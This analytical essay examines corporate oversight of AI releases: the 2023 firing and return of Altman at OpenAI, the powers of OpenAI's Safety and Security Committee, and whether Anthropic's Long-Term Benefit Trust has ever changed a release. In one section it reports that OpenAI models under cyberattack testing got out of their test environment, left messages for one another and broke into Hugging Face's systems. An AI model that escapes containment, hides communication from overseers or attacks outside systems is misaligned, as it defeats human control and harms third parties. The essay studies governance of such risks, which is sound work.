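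Altman and the independent directors had also been fighting over who should sit on the board. The board had considered adding Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for work on AI safety. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over new members and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds instead. In April 2023, Altman had suggested that D'Angelo should leave, saying he had a conflict of interest because Quora's chatbot product used models from several AI companies. Toner thought this plainly fell outside the directors' agreed rule on conflicts, and suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had become a more active director. The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which he had not told them while he counted as an independent director.

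All of this comes from one side of the dispute, but it is relevant to motive because each side had reason to think the other was trying to take control of the board.

Several facts bear on how much weight WilmerHale's finding should carry against the testimony. OpenAI released only a summary. Taylor and Summers, who OpenAI (2023) said would oversee the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled, without much certainty, that Taylor himself had mentioned his long connection with Altman as a possible conflict. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk, complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

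The finding on motive is attributed evidence, because an interested party published it and did not release the underlying report. McCauley's testimony is documented, though much of it is her briefly agreeing with a lawyer's leading questions two years after the event. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", and a list of complaints she wrote in September 2022 supports this, since it is mostly about chaos and shifting priorities. No witness or exhibit has shown that the directors feared a particular model.

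On balance, the board fired Altman to restore its oversight, and misleading statements about safety reviews were among the main reasons the directors thought they had lost it. The record contains no sign that the firing delayed a release or added a safeguard, but it did remove Altman as OpenAI's leader for four days. Given how Microsoft reacted, investors would probably not have removed him, so the nonprofit's control affected the decision. But ordinary company boards also dismiss executives who mislead them, so the firing does not prove that a duty to the mission led the directors to do something a diligent commercial board would have refused to do.

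### Why the decision did not hold

No one legally overruled the board. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote. But the employees could leave, and Nadella's offer to hire them made leaving much easier. They could keep their colleagues and their boss, and Microsoft already supplied the computing power they used.

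The employees' shares in OpenAI were a harder problem. During the talks with Microsoft, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Nobody knows whether Microsoft would have paid that much, because the board agreed to Altman's return first.

A threat to destroy the company should have had less force against OpenAI's directors than against most, because they owed their duty to a mission that could outlive the company or even require closing it. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought that might be true in extreme circumstances but was definitely false at the time.

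Microsoft's offer made Toner's position much harder to defend, because the directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI and still lost nearly everything that made it worth controlling. If almost everyone moved to Microsoft, the same people would go on building the same kind of AI, with no nonprofit above them. Musk's lawyers say in a court filing that Microsoft's 2023 agreement also gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from artificial general intelligence. Zilis remembered Nadella describing Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them".

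Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way about the firing. He had vested shares worth about $4 billion, based on Lightcap's two figures, but testified that he was not worried about losing them.

Murati's change of side probably hurt the board more, because the directors had planned to put her in charge. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially strengthened the board's own, and that Murati then seemed uninterested in telling her staff so. Toner said Murati wanted the board to make the decision legitimate before she would serve, and didn't see that her own support could have done that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati said the board had not followed a process anyone could trust,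 and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

### Failed control, bad preparation or a mistake

Some people take the reversal as proof that a board meant to protect a mission cannot keep control when enough money is at stake. Their strongest evidence is that the board gave in within days, without a lawsuit or a shareholder vote, because OpenAI's staff and main investor opposed the firing. A leading AI company depends on a few hundred people whom other companies would gladly hire, and on a supplier of computing power, and no charter can oblige either to stay. But this view generalises from a single case, in which the board gave staff very little reason to support it. The employees' motives were also mixed. They had shares to protect, but they wrote in their letter that the board had undermined the mission.

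Another explanation is that these particular directors prepared badly, and much evidence supports this. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They believed the firing would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour and his description of the firing as "amateur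 city".

The directors had a reason for secrecy before the announcement. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A board that suspects its chief executive of manipulating people can hardly consult those people widely before firing him. But that does not explain why the directors gave so little detail afterward. They could have prepared a fuller account for Friday afternoon and obtained a firm commitment from Murati to defend it.

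The third view is that the firing was a mistake and the reversal corrected it. The new board unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", though a board may reasonably dismiss someone it is not obliged to dismiss. Sutskever had sent his memo to just three people, so most of the 750 people who signed the letter had probably never seen the case against Altman, which makes the letter weaker evidence. Murati, who had seen the case, wanted him back, but she also testified that after his return he still put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

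These explanations overlap, and the first two could easily both be true. Murati and Sutskever's reversal is compatible with either. They knew the evidence well and signed the letter anyway, which seems to count against the idea that explaining the decision better would have saved it. But both said they feared the company's collapse, which was close because hundreds of less informed people were threatening to leave.

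The messages that Microsoft's leaders and OpenAI's senior staff sent in the first day or two, before the walkout grew, would help explain why the board's decision was reversed. If Nadella insisted on Altman's return whatever the board's reasons, that would suggest that commercial pressure would have defeated any board. If he asked for reasons and was ready to work with Murati until none came, the directors' poor preparation would look decisive. A second case would be an even better test if the board of a leading AI company removed its head, published its reasons and had a successor who had agreed to defend the decision.

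To judge whether the firing was a mistake, an outsider would need the safety panel's log of what it approved for GPT-4, the dates of the test in India, and Kwon's messages about GPT-4 Turbo. If these records matched what Altman had told people, the directors acted on bad information. If not, the directors had cause, though one could still argue that dismissal was too harsh. WilmerHale's full report may well cover all of this.

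So far, the explanation for Altman's return with the most direct evidence is that the board prepared badly. This offers little reassurance, because better preparation would have made fewer employees want to leave, but they would still have been able to. A board or trust responsible for the mission of a company like OpenAI needs to persuade much of the staff, and its charter does not mention this.

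### What changed afterwards

Altman's return largely settled the argument over who should sit on the board. In March 2024 he regained his seat and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI stressed their experience of leading large organisations and dealing with regulators. None of them was one of the four safety specialists the old board had considered. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the directors who arrived after Altman's return worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In late 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and she then left.

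The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy. Some of these match complaints from before the firing. The conflict-of-interest policy came after the dispute over Altman's startup fund, and the hotline lets executives report concerns without passing screenshots through a colleague on the board. The firing probably made these changes happen sooner, though a company growing that fast might have adopted them anyway. The Safety and Security Committee came later in 2024, and the 2025 restructuring moved the power to dismiss the chief executive to the company's own board.

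The episode may also have changed how seriously managers take the threat of dismissal. OpenAI's managers now know that a board was willing to fire the chief executive with almost no warning, which might make them more careful about what they tell directors. They also know that he returned within days and that three of the four directors who voted against him lost their seats. Any director considering another dismissal has to expect another walkout and plan a response before the vote.

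## Has OpenAI's nonprofit changed a model release since 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit has probably changed model releases since 2023, at least by moving some launch dates. The best evidence is brief testimony from Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell a reporter whether it had ever held up a model.

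### From an advisory panel to a check on launches

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, soon after the company had begun training its next flagship model. The committee could make recommendations to the full board, but the announcement gave it no power to stop anything (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, were also members. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The people who built the models and wanted to release them therefore helped decide what the committee told the board about safety.

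The SSC's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, which led to changes in the committee itself. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC became an "independent Board oversight committee" in September 2024. Kolter became chair, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Altman left. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and it could, "along with the full board", delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns.

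Those five words matter because Altman sat on the full board. If the committee needed the board's agreement, it had less power in 2024 than the headline suggested. The October 2025 agreements removed most of the doubt by giving the power to the committee itself, which was by then a committee of the Foundation. But Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

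The earliest release that OpenAI has publicly linked to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is o1, from September 2024. The SSC reviewed the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI did not say that the committee had asked for any change, so its account does not show whether the review influenced the release.

### Kolter's two answers

Days after the restructuring, Kolter told Associated Press reporter O'Brien that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever had to halt a release or demand safeguards, because its proceedings were confidential.

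Kolter gave more detail in court. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring who work at two advocacy groups, quotes his testimony from the trial transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that "in many other times" the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He said the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

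By Kolter's account, managers waited to release models until they had answered questions from the final review. These delays are good evidence that the review is more than a formality, because otherwise managers could have released the models and sent the data later.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may have accepted the requests because they respected the committee's authority, or because they knew it could turn a request into an order. They may also have wanted more time themselves, or the delays may have seemed too short to contest. Under Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition, a request that everybody welcomed would not be an exercise of power. It could still have changed the decision if managers would have launched on the original date without it.

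Kolter did not say in his testimony which models were delayed, when, for how long, or what engineers did in the meantime, so it gives little basis for measuring the effect. His account would fit a minor model held for two days while a test finished or a flagship model held for two months while engineers rebuilt its defences against misuse. When he described the committee's power in 2025, he connected delays to safeguards, which makes it somewhat more likely that the two requests were about more than dates. But he was describing what the committee could do, and nobody has disclosed whether a model was released with different safeguards because of it.

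The missing dates also make it hard to interpret his earlier silence. When he spoke to O'Brien in November 2025, he was keeping real interventions confidential if both requests had already been made, but he may have had none to disclose if both came later. Outsiders could not tell which was true at the time, so they should not have taken his refusal to answer as a sign that the committee was idle.

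### How much is the testimony worth?

Kolter testified under oath about something he knew firsthand. Lying about the number of formal requests would have been a foolish risk, because the committee presumably keeps records of them and its other members would know if he had invented one.

Kolter also had a stake in how his testimony was received, because he chairs the committee whose record he was describing and sits on the board of the nonprofit that Musk accused OpenAI of betraying. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Evidence that the committee held back models would rebut that claim, so Kolter had a reason to include marginal cases in his count. His phrase "sort of formally" could include an email asking for another week.

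Two things make his testimony more credible. The number he gave is small, and a witness trying to impress a jury might have been tempted to blur the formal requests into the "many other times". Not For Private Gain, which calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, also accepted his testimony and relied on it to rate OpenAI compliant with the term that lets the SSC halt releases.

The trial was unlikely to reveal much more about the SSC. The judge had warned the lawyers early on that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC7 News reported, and Musk's side had little to gain from helping Kolter describe a working safety committee in detail. The verdict was based on the time limit and did not address whether the SSC does its job.

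Some of his claims are more reliable than others. His claim that the committee made two formal requests is about as reliable as one person's testimony can be. His claim that its questions caused delays is less certain, because a committee chair knows when his own question is unanswered but may not know about other causes of delay, such as a fault that engineers are fixing or a shortage of computing power. His claim that nobody pushed back is the least certain, because he would have heard only the objections that managers chose to raise with him.

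Taken together, this is still the strongest public evidence that either OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust has affected a model release. It supports the modest claim that some OpenAI models came out later than they would have without the committee.

### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

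OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that during May and June, models in training found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and that an internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". In early July the models' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, testing resumed, and the break-in followed within days. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected its own models to it.

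Nobody has said whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI's account makes it unlikely that the committee had a useful warning, because even the leaders who handled the early July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Part-time directors would have had less direct knowledge of events than those leaders.

The committee had the authority to ask, because its remit under the 2025 agreements covers safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them. But OpenAI and Kolter have described a routine built around launches, with a briefing on the safety tests, some questions, and then a final review. A research model with no launch date might never come up. If that is what happened, the committee did not know in time to step in.

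The SSC did have some part afterwards. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", which could mean anything from directing the inquiry to reading a draft. OpenAI's August 26 summary of its findings names the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped check them, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which independently investigated the models' behaviour. The summary does not mention the SSC, even where it promises clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting one, although a body with the power to halt a release would be an obvious candidate for at least the most serious cases.

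### Who paused Astra?

OpenAI was preparing another model, Astra, at the same time. Astra took no part in the attack, but its development slowed too:

- After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
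- On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back for longer than the rest.
- On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

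This was a real slowdown. OpenAI said that making its research safer came "at significant cost", and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that this work delayed parts of the model's release as well as its development. But OpenAI writes that "we" made every one of these decisions, and *Path to Astra* never mentions the SSC, even where it says the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, assigns these decisions to management. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees the result. The framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, so managers who followed it would have slowed Astra without any intervention by the nonprofit.

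They had other reasons as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. OpenAI's models had just broken into someone else's servers, which was reason enough to act without a committee's prompting. Pressure from a regulator is a less likely cause. The California attorney general's office opened an investigation of the incident, but it was reported in early September, when the main pauses were already over. Managers may have expected it, however.

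The SSC may also have insisted on the pauses or their length. Kolter's testimony does not show whether it did, because he gave it in May, before any of this happened. The two requests he described therefore do not include Astra.

OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the committee was not behind the slowdown. The company was under heavy criticism that summer and had good reason to show that an independent body was in charge of safety. Its spokesperson had done so in July by bringing up the SSC, which no law required. If the committee had ordered a pause in August, saying so would have been good publicity, but it would also have meant admitting that management had wanted to go faster, which companies rarely volunteer. The evidence on Astra is compatible with the committee having shaped the pauses or only having been told about them.

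### Part-time directors and borrowed eyes

The SSC had very little help of its own during those weeks. Its members are part-time directors with other jobs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the known ones work on grants and general operations. As of September it had no chief executive. The 2025 agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract that sets out this support is not public.

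Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A committee can supervise research without doing any, but it needs someone who can tell it that a test is missing or that a reassuring result rests on a poor experiment. If everyone who could do so works for the company, the committee depends on the people it is supposed to check for its information about the models, as the old board did in 2023.

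The best evidence that the committee can cope is Kolter's testimony that it asked for more data "many other times" before approving a model. Those requests show that members at least noticed something was missing.

Changes inside the company may have made the committee's work harder. OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber dangers into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for this change, which is that warnings sent to a central team can simply be filed, while analysts who sit beside the engineers know the models better. The change may well improve the assessments, but it is less obviously good for a committee of outsiders, who could once turn to a single team whose job was to look for risks and must now gather information from several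 teams with products to ship.

Staff can also approach directors directly. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and two other bodies as the holders of "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". One of the researchers had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Another said he had talked to board members and top executives about his work on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. So at least some directors had a source of information besides management's briefings.

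The three deny breaking any rules, and their letter gives only their side. They worry that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, this could considerably damage the SSC, which has no staff of its own and relies on employees who are willing to report problems.

### In which role do the directors act?

Until September 2026, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company. O'Brien reported in 2025 that the three SSC members besides Kolter were on the company's board.

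The two boards have mostly the same members, which limits what can be inferred from Kolter's remark about pushback. When the committee asks the company to wait, three of the four people asking also sit on the company's board. They can settle a disagreement among themselves before anyone writes it down, and the company's board is unlikely to object to a request that several of its own members have just made.

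Serving on both boards should matter less in law than it seems to, because on safety questions a director like D'Angelo owes the same duty to the mission on either board. In practice, the difficulty is that a director who has approved a sales forecast must set it aside when deciding a safety question. Some directors also have their own business interests to set aside, as D'Angelo does because his company, Quora, is a major customer of OpenAI.

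The overlap also makes it harder to tell what the *nonprofit* adds. An ordinary technology company could let a board safety committee, chaired by a cautious professor, postpone launches, and that committee might have asked for the same two delays. Crediting the delays to nonprofit control would require evidence that OpenAI's committee asked for something a commercial board would have refused, and nothing in Kolter's testimony shows that.

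The nonprofit does make the committee more durable. A commercial board could quickly abolish its safety committee, whereas OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that the SSC will keep its powers. Managers who know the committee will last have more reason to take its questions seriously. This may be how nonprofit control has most affected releases, though it would leave little evidence.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

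Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9, 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit alignment research group. He has also tested advanced models for the US government. He was one of the four safety specialists the old board had considered before it fired Altman. The OpenAI Foundation said he would attend meetings of the company's board as a nonvoting observer.

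In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

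The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI until late October to find a second director from outside the company's board, and Christiano met that requirement about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, describes the timing, soon after the Hugging Face incident, as a public relations move. That may be part of the reason, but the deadline and the bad press explain only why OpenAI needed to appoint somebody. A board that wanted to comply quietly could have chosen a respected person who had published less about the end of human control. The choice of Christiano is weak evidence that the directors either want more resistance or are at least prepared to accept it.

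He joined after the two requests in Kolter's testimony and the summer's pauses, so he cannot have influenced them. He should help most by making the committee less dependent on company staff, since he knows from his own work which tests a dangerous model should face and what a bad result looks like. But he is one part-time member, and in his government job he has to recuse himself from OpenAI business and from model evaluations. If the other members are the same as in 2025, three of the committee's five members still sit on the company's board.

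Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to the SSC, because outsiders mostly cannot see what it does.

### The missing annual report

The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and it could use that report to disclose more about the nonprofit's role in releases. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none appears to have come out by early December.

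Its publication might not reveal anything about the SSC. OpenAI has to demonstrate progress toward its mission, which it could do by describing grants, cures and free ChatGPT accounts without mentioning a delayed model. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and how the committee used its power over releases. Confidentiality is a weak objection, at least for the two formal requests, because Kolter has already told a court that they happened, and naming the models and dates would reveal little about what the committee's members said to one another.

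## What does the absence of a public veto by Anthropic's Trust tell us?

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. By early December 2026, there was no public case of the Trust blocking or delaying a model. Nobody has testified about the Trust's dealings with management, as Kolter did about the delays at OpenAI. Apart from one anonymous remark about a model called Mythos, there is no public evidence on whether the Trust has ever changed a release.

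Whether the absence of a public veto means the Trust does nothing, as many people believe, depends on how likely outsiders were to hear about a block and on what a block would look like, given that the trustees cannot order one.

### How the Trust could stop a release

The Trust's only formal power over decisions is choosing directors. In its October filing to sell shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

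To stop a launch that management wanted, the trustees would therefore need most of the board to vote against it, and might have to replace directors who refused. Even if they succeeded, the minutes would record a board decision, so someone looking for a "Trust veto" might not find one.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, the company's closest equivalent to OpenAI's SSC. KSL reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. But KSL mentions no power for the committee to halt a release, and its two members cannot outvote the rest of the board.

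Directors chosen by the Trust have also had little time in which they could have blocked a launch on their own. As of late October 2026, they had held enough votes to do so for only a little over five weeks. Anthropic announced on April 14 that they had become a majority of the board, and that majority ended when Jay Kreps resigned on May 22. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) still listed a vacancy in late October.

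The trustees lacked the votes for a veto during most of the three years, which makes the absence of one much less surprising. They may also have been timid or content with what management was doing. They could still give advice, and managers knew that a majority was coming.

When Bilanz wrote that the Trust can stop company decisions, it may have meant a more direct power under undisclosed terms. loops noticed that the September 2026 charter refers to a Voting Agreement, which was also not public. The Trust apparently signed this agreement, which might require it to fill its seats in certain ways. A hidden veto over models is unlikely, because a company selling shares has to warn investors about anything that could hold up its main product.

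### What the trustees hear, and the Mythos rollout

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the trustees receive notice of model launches and that weekly meetings keep them in contact with management. A trustee who hears of a plan early can object while it is still easy to change. But notice on the day before a launch would help little, and frequent meetings could also draw the trustees towards management's view of the risks. Weekly contact is demanding for people with other jobs. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a Washington think tank.

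The only specific claim about a release comes from one anonymous source, who told the Financial Times that the trustees had encouraged the limited rollout of Claude Mythos Preview. This model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems, and did not offer it to the public.

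If true, this would be the Trust's clearest known contribution to a release. But "encouraged" could truthfully describe at least two quite different events. Management may have planned to sell Mythos to everybody and changed its mind after the trustees objected, or it may have proposed the limited rollout itself at a weekly meeting, where the trustees said it was an excellent idea. The trustees would have changed the decision only in the first case.

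The second story is easy to believe. Anthropic's managers had spent years warning about models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and it would have hurt their business if one of their own models had broken into a bank. A limited rollout also takes less computing capacity. The trustees could not have forced the decision, since the rollout began about a week before Anthropic announced that the Trust's directors were a majority.

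The source may also have had a motive for making the claim. By September, with the sale of shares only weeks away, investors and journalists were asking whether the Trust mattered, so anyone close to Anthropic or the Trust had a reason to offer an example. The claim may still be true, but it is attributed evidence. Even if confirmed, it would only be compatible with influence until somebody established what management had planned before the trustees spoke.

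The trustees also describe their own work in a commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's review of what it does for the public. Anthropic publishes the commentary and the trustees are writing about their own performance, so both have an interest in making the relationship look healthy. General approval from the trustees would be consistent with the Trust having fought for the company's safety measures, but also with its having received them as a finished draft. A commentary is strong evidence when it names a decision and describes what management planned before the trustees objected.

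### How much should three silent years change anyone's mind?

The numbers in this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose a trust is "strong" if it can make management give way over a release and "weak" if it cannot. Someone who has no idea which kind Anthropic has might start by giving each a 50% chance.

Now suppose that a strong trust would produce a publicly known block in 10% of years. A weak one would produce one in 1% of years, perhaps because managers who wanted a delay anyway let the trustees take the credit. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of three silent years is 0.9³, or about 73%, with a strong trust and 0.99³, or about 97%, with a weak one. Bayes' rule then gives

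P(strong, given silence) = 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 43%

So three years without a public veto lower our observer's estimate only from 50% to 43%. At that rate, it would take more than 20 years without one to bring the estimate down to 10%.

But if a strong trust would produce a publicly known block in 60% of years, the chance of three years without one is only 0.4³, or 6.4%. The observer would then put the probability that the trust is strong at about 6%.

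| Chance per year that a strong trust would produce a public block | Belief after one silent year | Belief after three silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 43% |
| 30% | 41% | 26% |
| 60% | 29% | 6% |

The one-year column is for readers who think a block became a realistic possibility only in February 2026, when the Trust gained the right to elect a board majority. Even the most conspicuous kind of trust would have a 29% chance of going a year without a public veto.

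Most disagreements about what the absence of a public veto means are about which row to use. The yearly chance of a public block is the product of three chances: that the trustees and management disagree about a release during the year, that the trustees prevail by blocking it rather than by privately persuading management, and that the block becomes public. If these chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is 10%. To reach 60%, all three have to be high, for example 90%, 90% and 75%. That is hard to believe when management's own board selected the first trustees and the company keeps its board's deliberations confidential.

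The assumption that the years are independent is also doubtful, because if Anthropic is good at keeping secrets, it is good at it every year. Suppose blocks at Anthropic are equally likely to be conspicuous (the 60% row) or so well hidden that a strong trust looks exactly like a weak one. After three silent years, the observer would put the chance that the trust is strong at about 35%. Further silence barely lowers that figure, which never falls much below a third, because the silence is mostly evidence that Anthropic keeps secrets.

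In the first row, an observer's starting estimate matters more than the absence of a public veto. An observer who began at 80% would still be at 75% after three years without a veto, and one who began at 20% would be at 16%. Even a decade without a veto might not settle their disagreement about the Trust.

### How often does influence over companies stay private?

Nobody has measured how visible a body like the Trust would be. But researchers have occasionally seen inside similar relationships at other companies.

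For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of the issues they discussed, and management presented only one option in 99% of cases. Counting only votes against the chief executive would miss much of what the directors did. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or failed to vote with the chief executive.

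The setting resembles Anthropic's in that the largest owner had aims besides profit. But these were ordinary businesses dealing mostly with routine matters, and a decision to release a powerful model should provoke more argument than a decision about an office lease. The people in the minutes were also directors, while Anthropic's trustees are one step removed from the board.

Still, 3.3% can serve as a starting point. If Anthropic's board considered ten releases a year and had a 3.3% chance of openly disagreeing with management over each, about 28% of years would contain at least one open disagreement. If one in three of those became public, and the Trust's side always won, the yearly chance of a public block would be between 9% and 10%, which roughly matches the first row of the table.

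Investors' private negotiations are another comparison. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) draws on the letters that TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund for teachers and academics, exchanged with 45 companies it contacted about their governance between 1992 and 1996. The fund reached an agreement more than 95% of the time, and in more than 70% of cases it did so before any shareholder vote. The researchers confirmed that at least 87% of the companies had taken steps to comply.

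This is excellent evidence that a determined outsider can get its way in private. Shareholder votes alone would not have shown most of the fund's successes. If a strong trust won an argument over a release every other year, and outsiders heard about 30% of its victories, the yearly rate of publicly known victories would be 15%. Three years without a reported victory would then lower a 50% probability that the trust is strong to about 39%.

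But the fund's success rate is weak evidence of how often Anthropic's trustees would succeed. TIAA-CREF asked for changes that cost companies little, such as a more diverse board or confidential voting, and could put the matter to a public vote if a company refused. Holding back a leading AI model for two months could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales. Managers who would readily change a voting procedure for a pension fund might strongly resist such a delay.

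In *Behind the Scenes* (2016), Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed 143 institutional investors, mostly very large ones. Over the previous five years, 63% had held discussions directly with a company's management, and 45% had talked privately to a board without management present. The investors reported this themselves, and those interested in governance were probably more likely to answer. The survey supports the idea that pressure is commonly private, but it did not measure how often that pressure changed anything.

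The three studies bear on how visible a strong trust would be, and they suggest that the lower rows of the table are too demanding. They can't make it more likely that the Trust is strong, because many investors who talk to managers in private achieve nothing and are just as quiet as those who succeed.

But some disputes do become public. Fried and Reiter (2026), in a critical analysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic are governed, also examined the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the deal left an independent board responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling there, and the independent board sued.

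Outsiders learned about that quarrel because the board lost. A board or trust may have no recourse except the courts or the press when management overrules it, but it has no need of either when it gets its way. The lack of public conflict around Anthropic's Trust is therefore better evidence against one scenario, in which the trustees objected strongly to a launch, lost, and were willing to say so. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because a trustee can also resign quietly, though the first two departures had other explanations. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with his work at the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

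### Is the Trust powerless?

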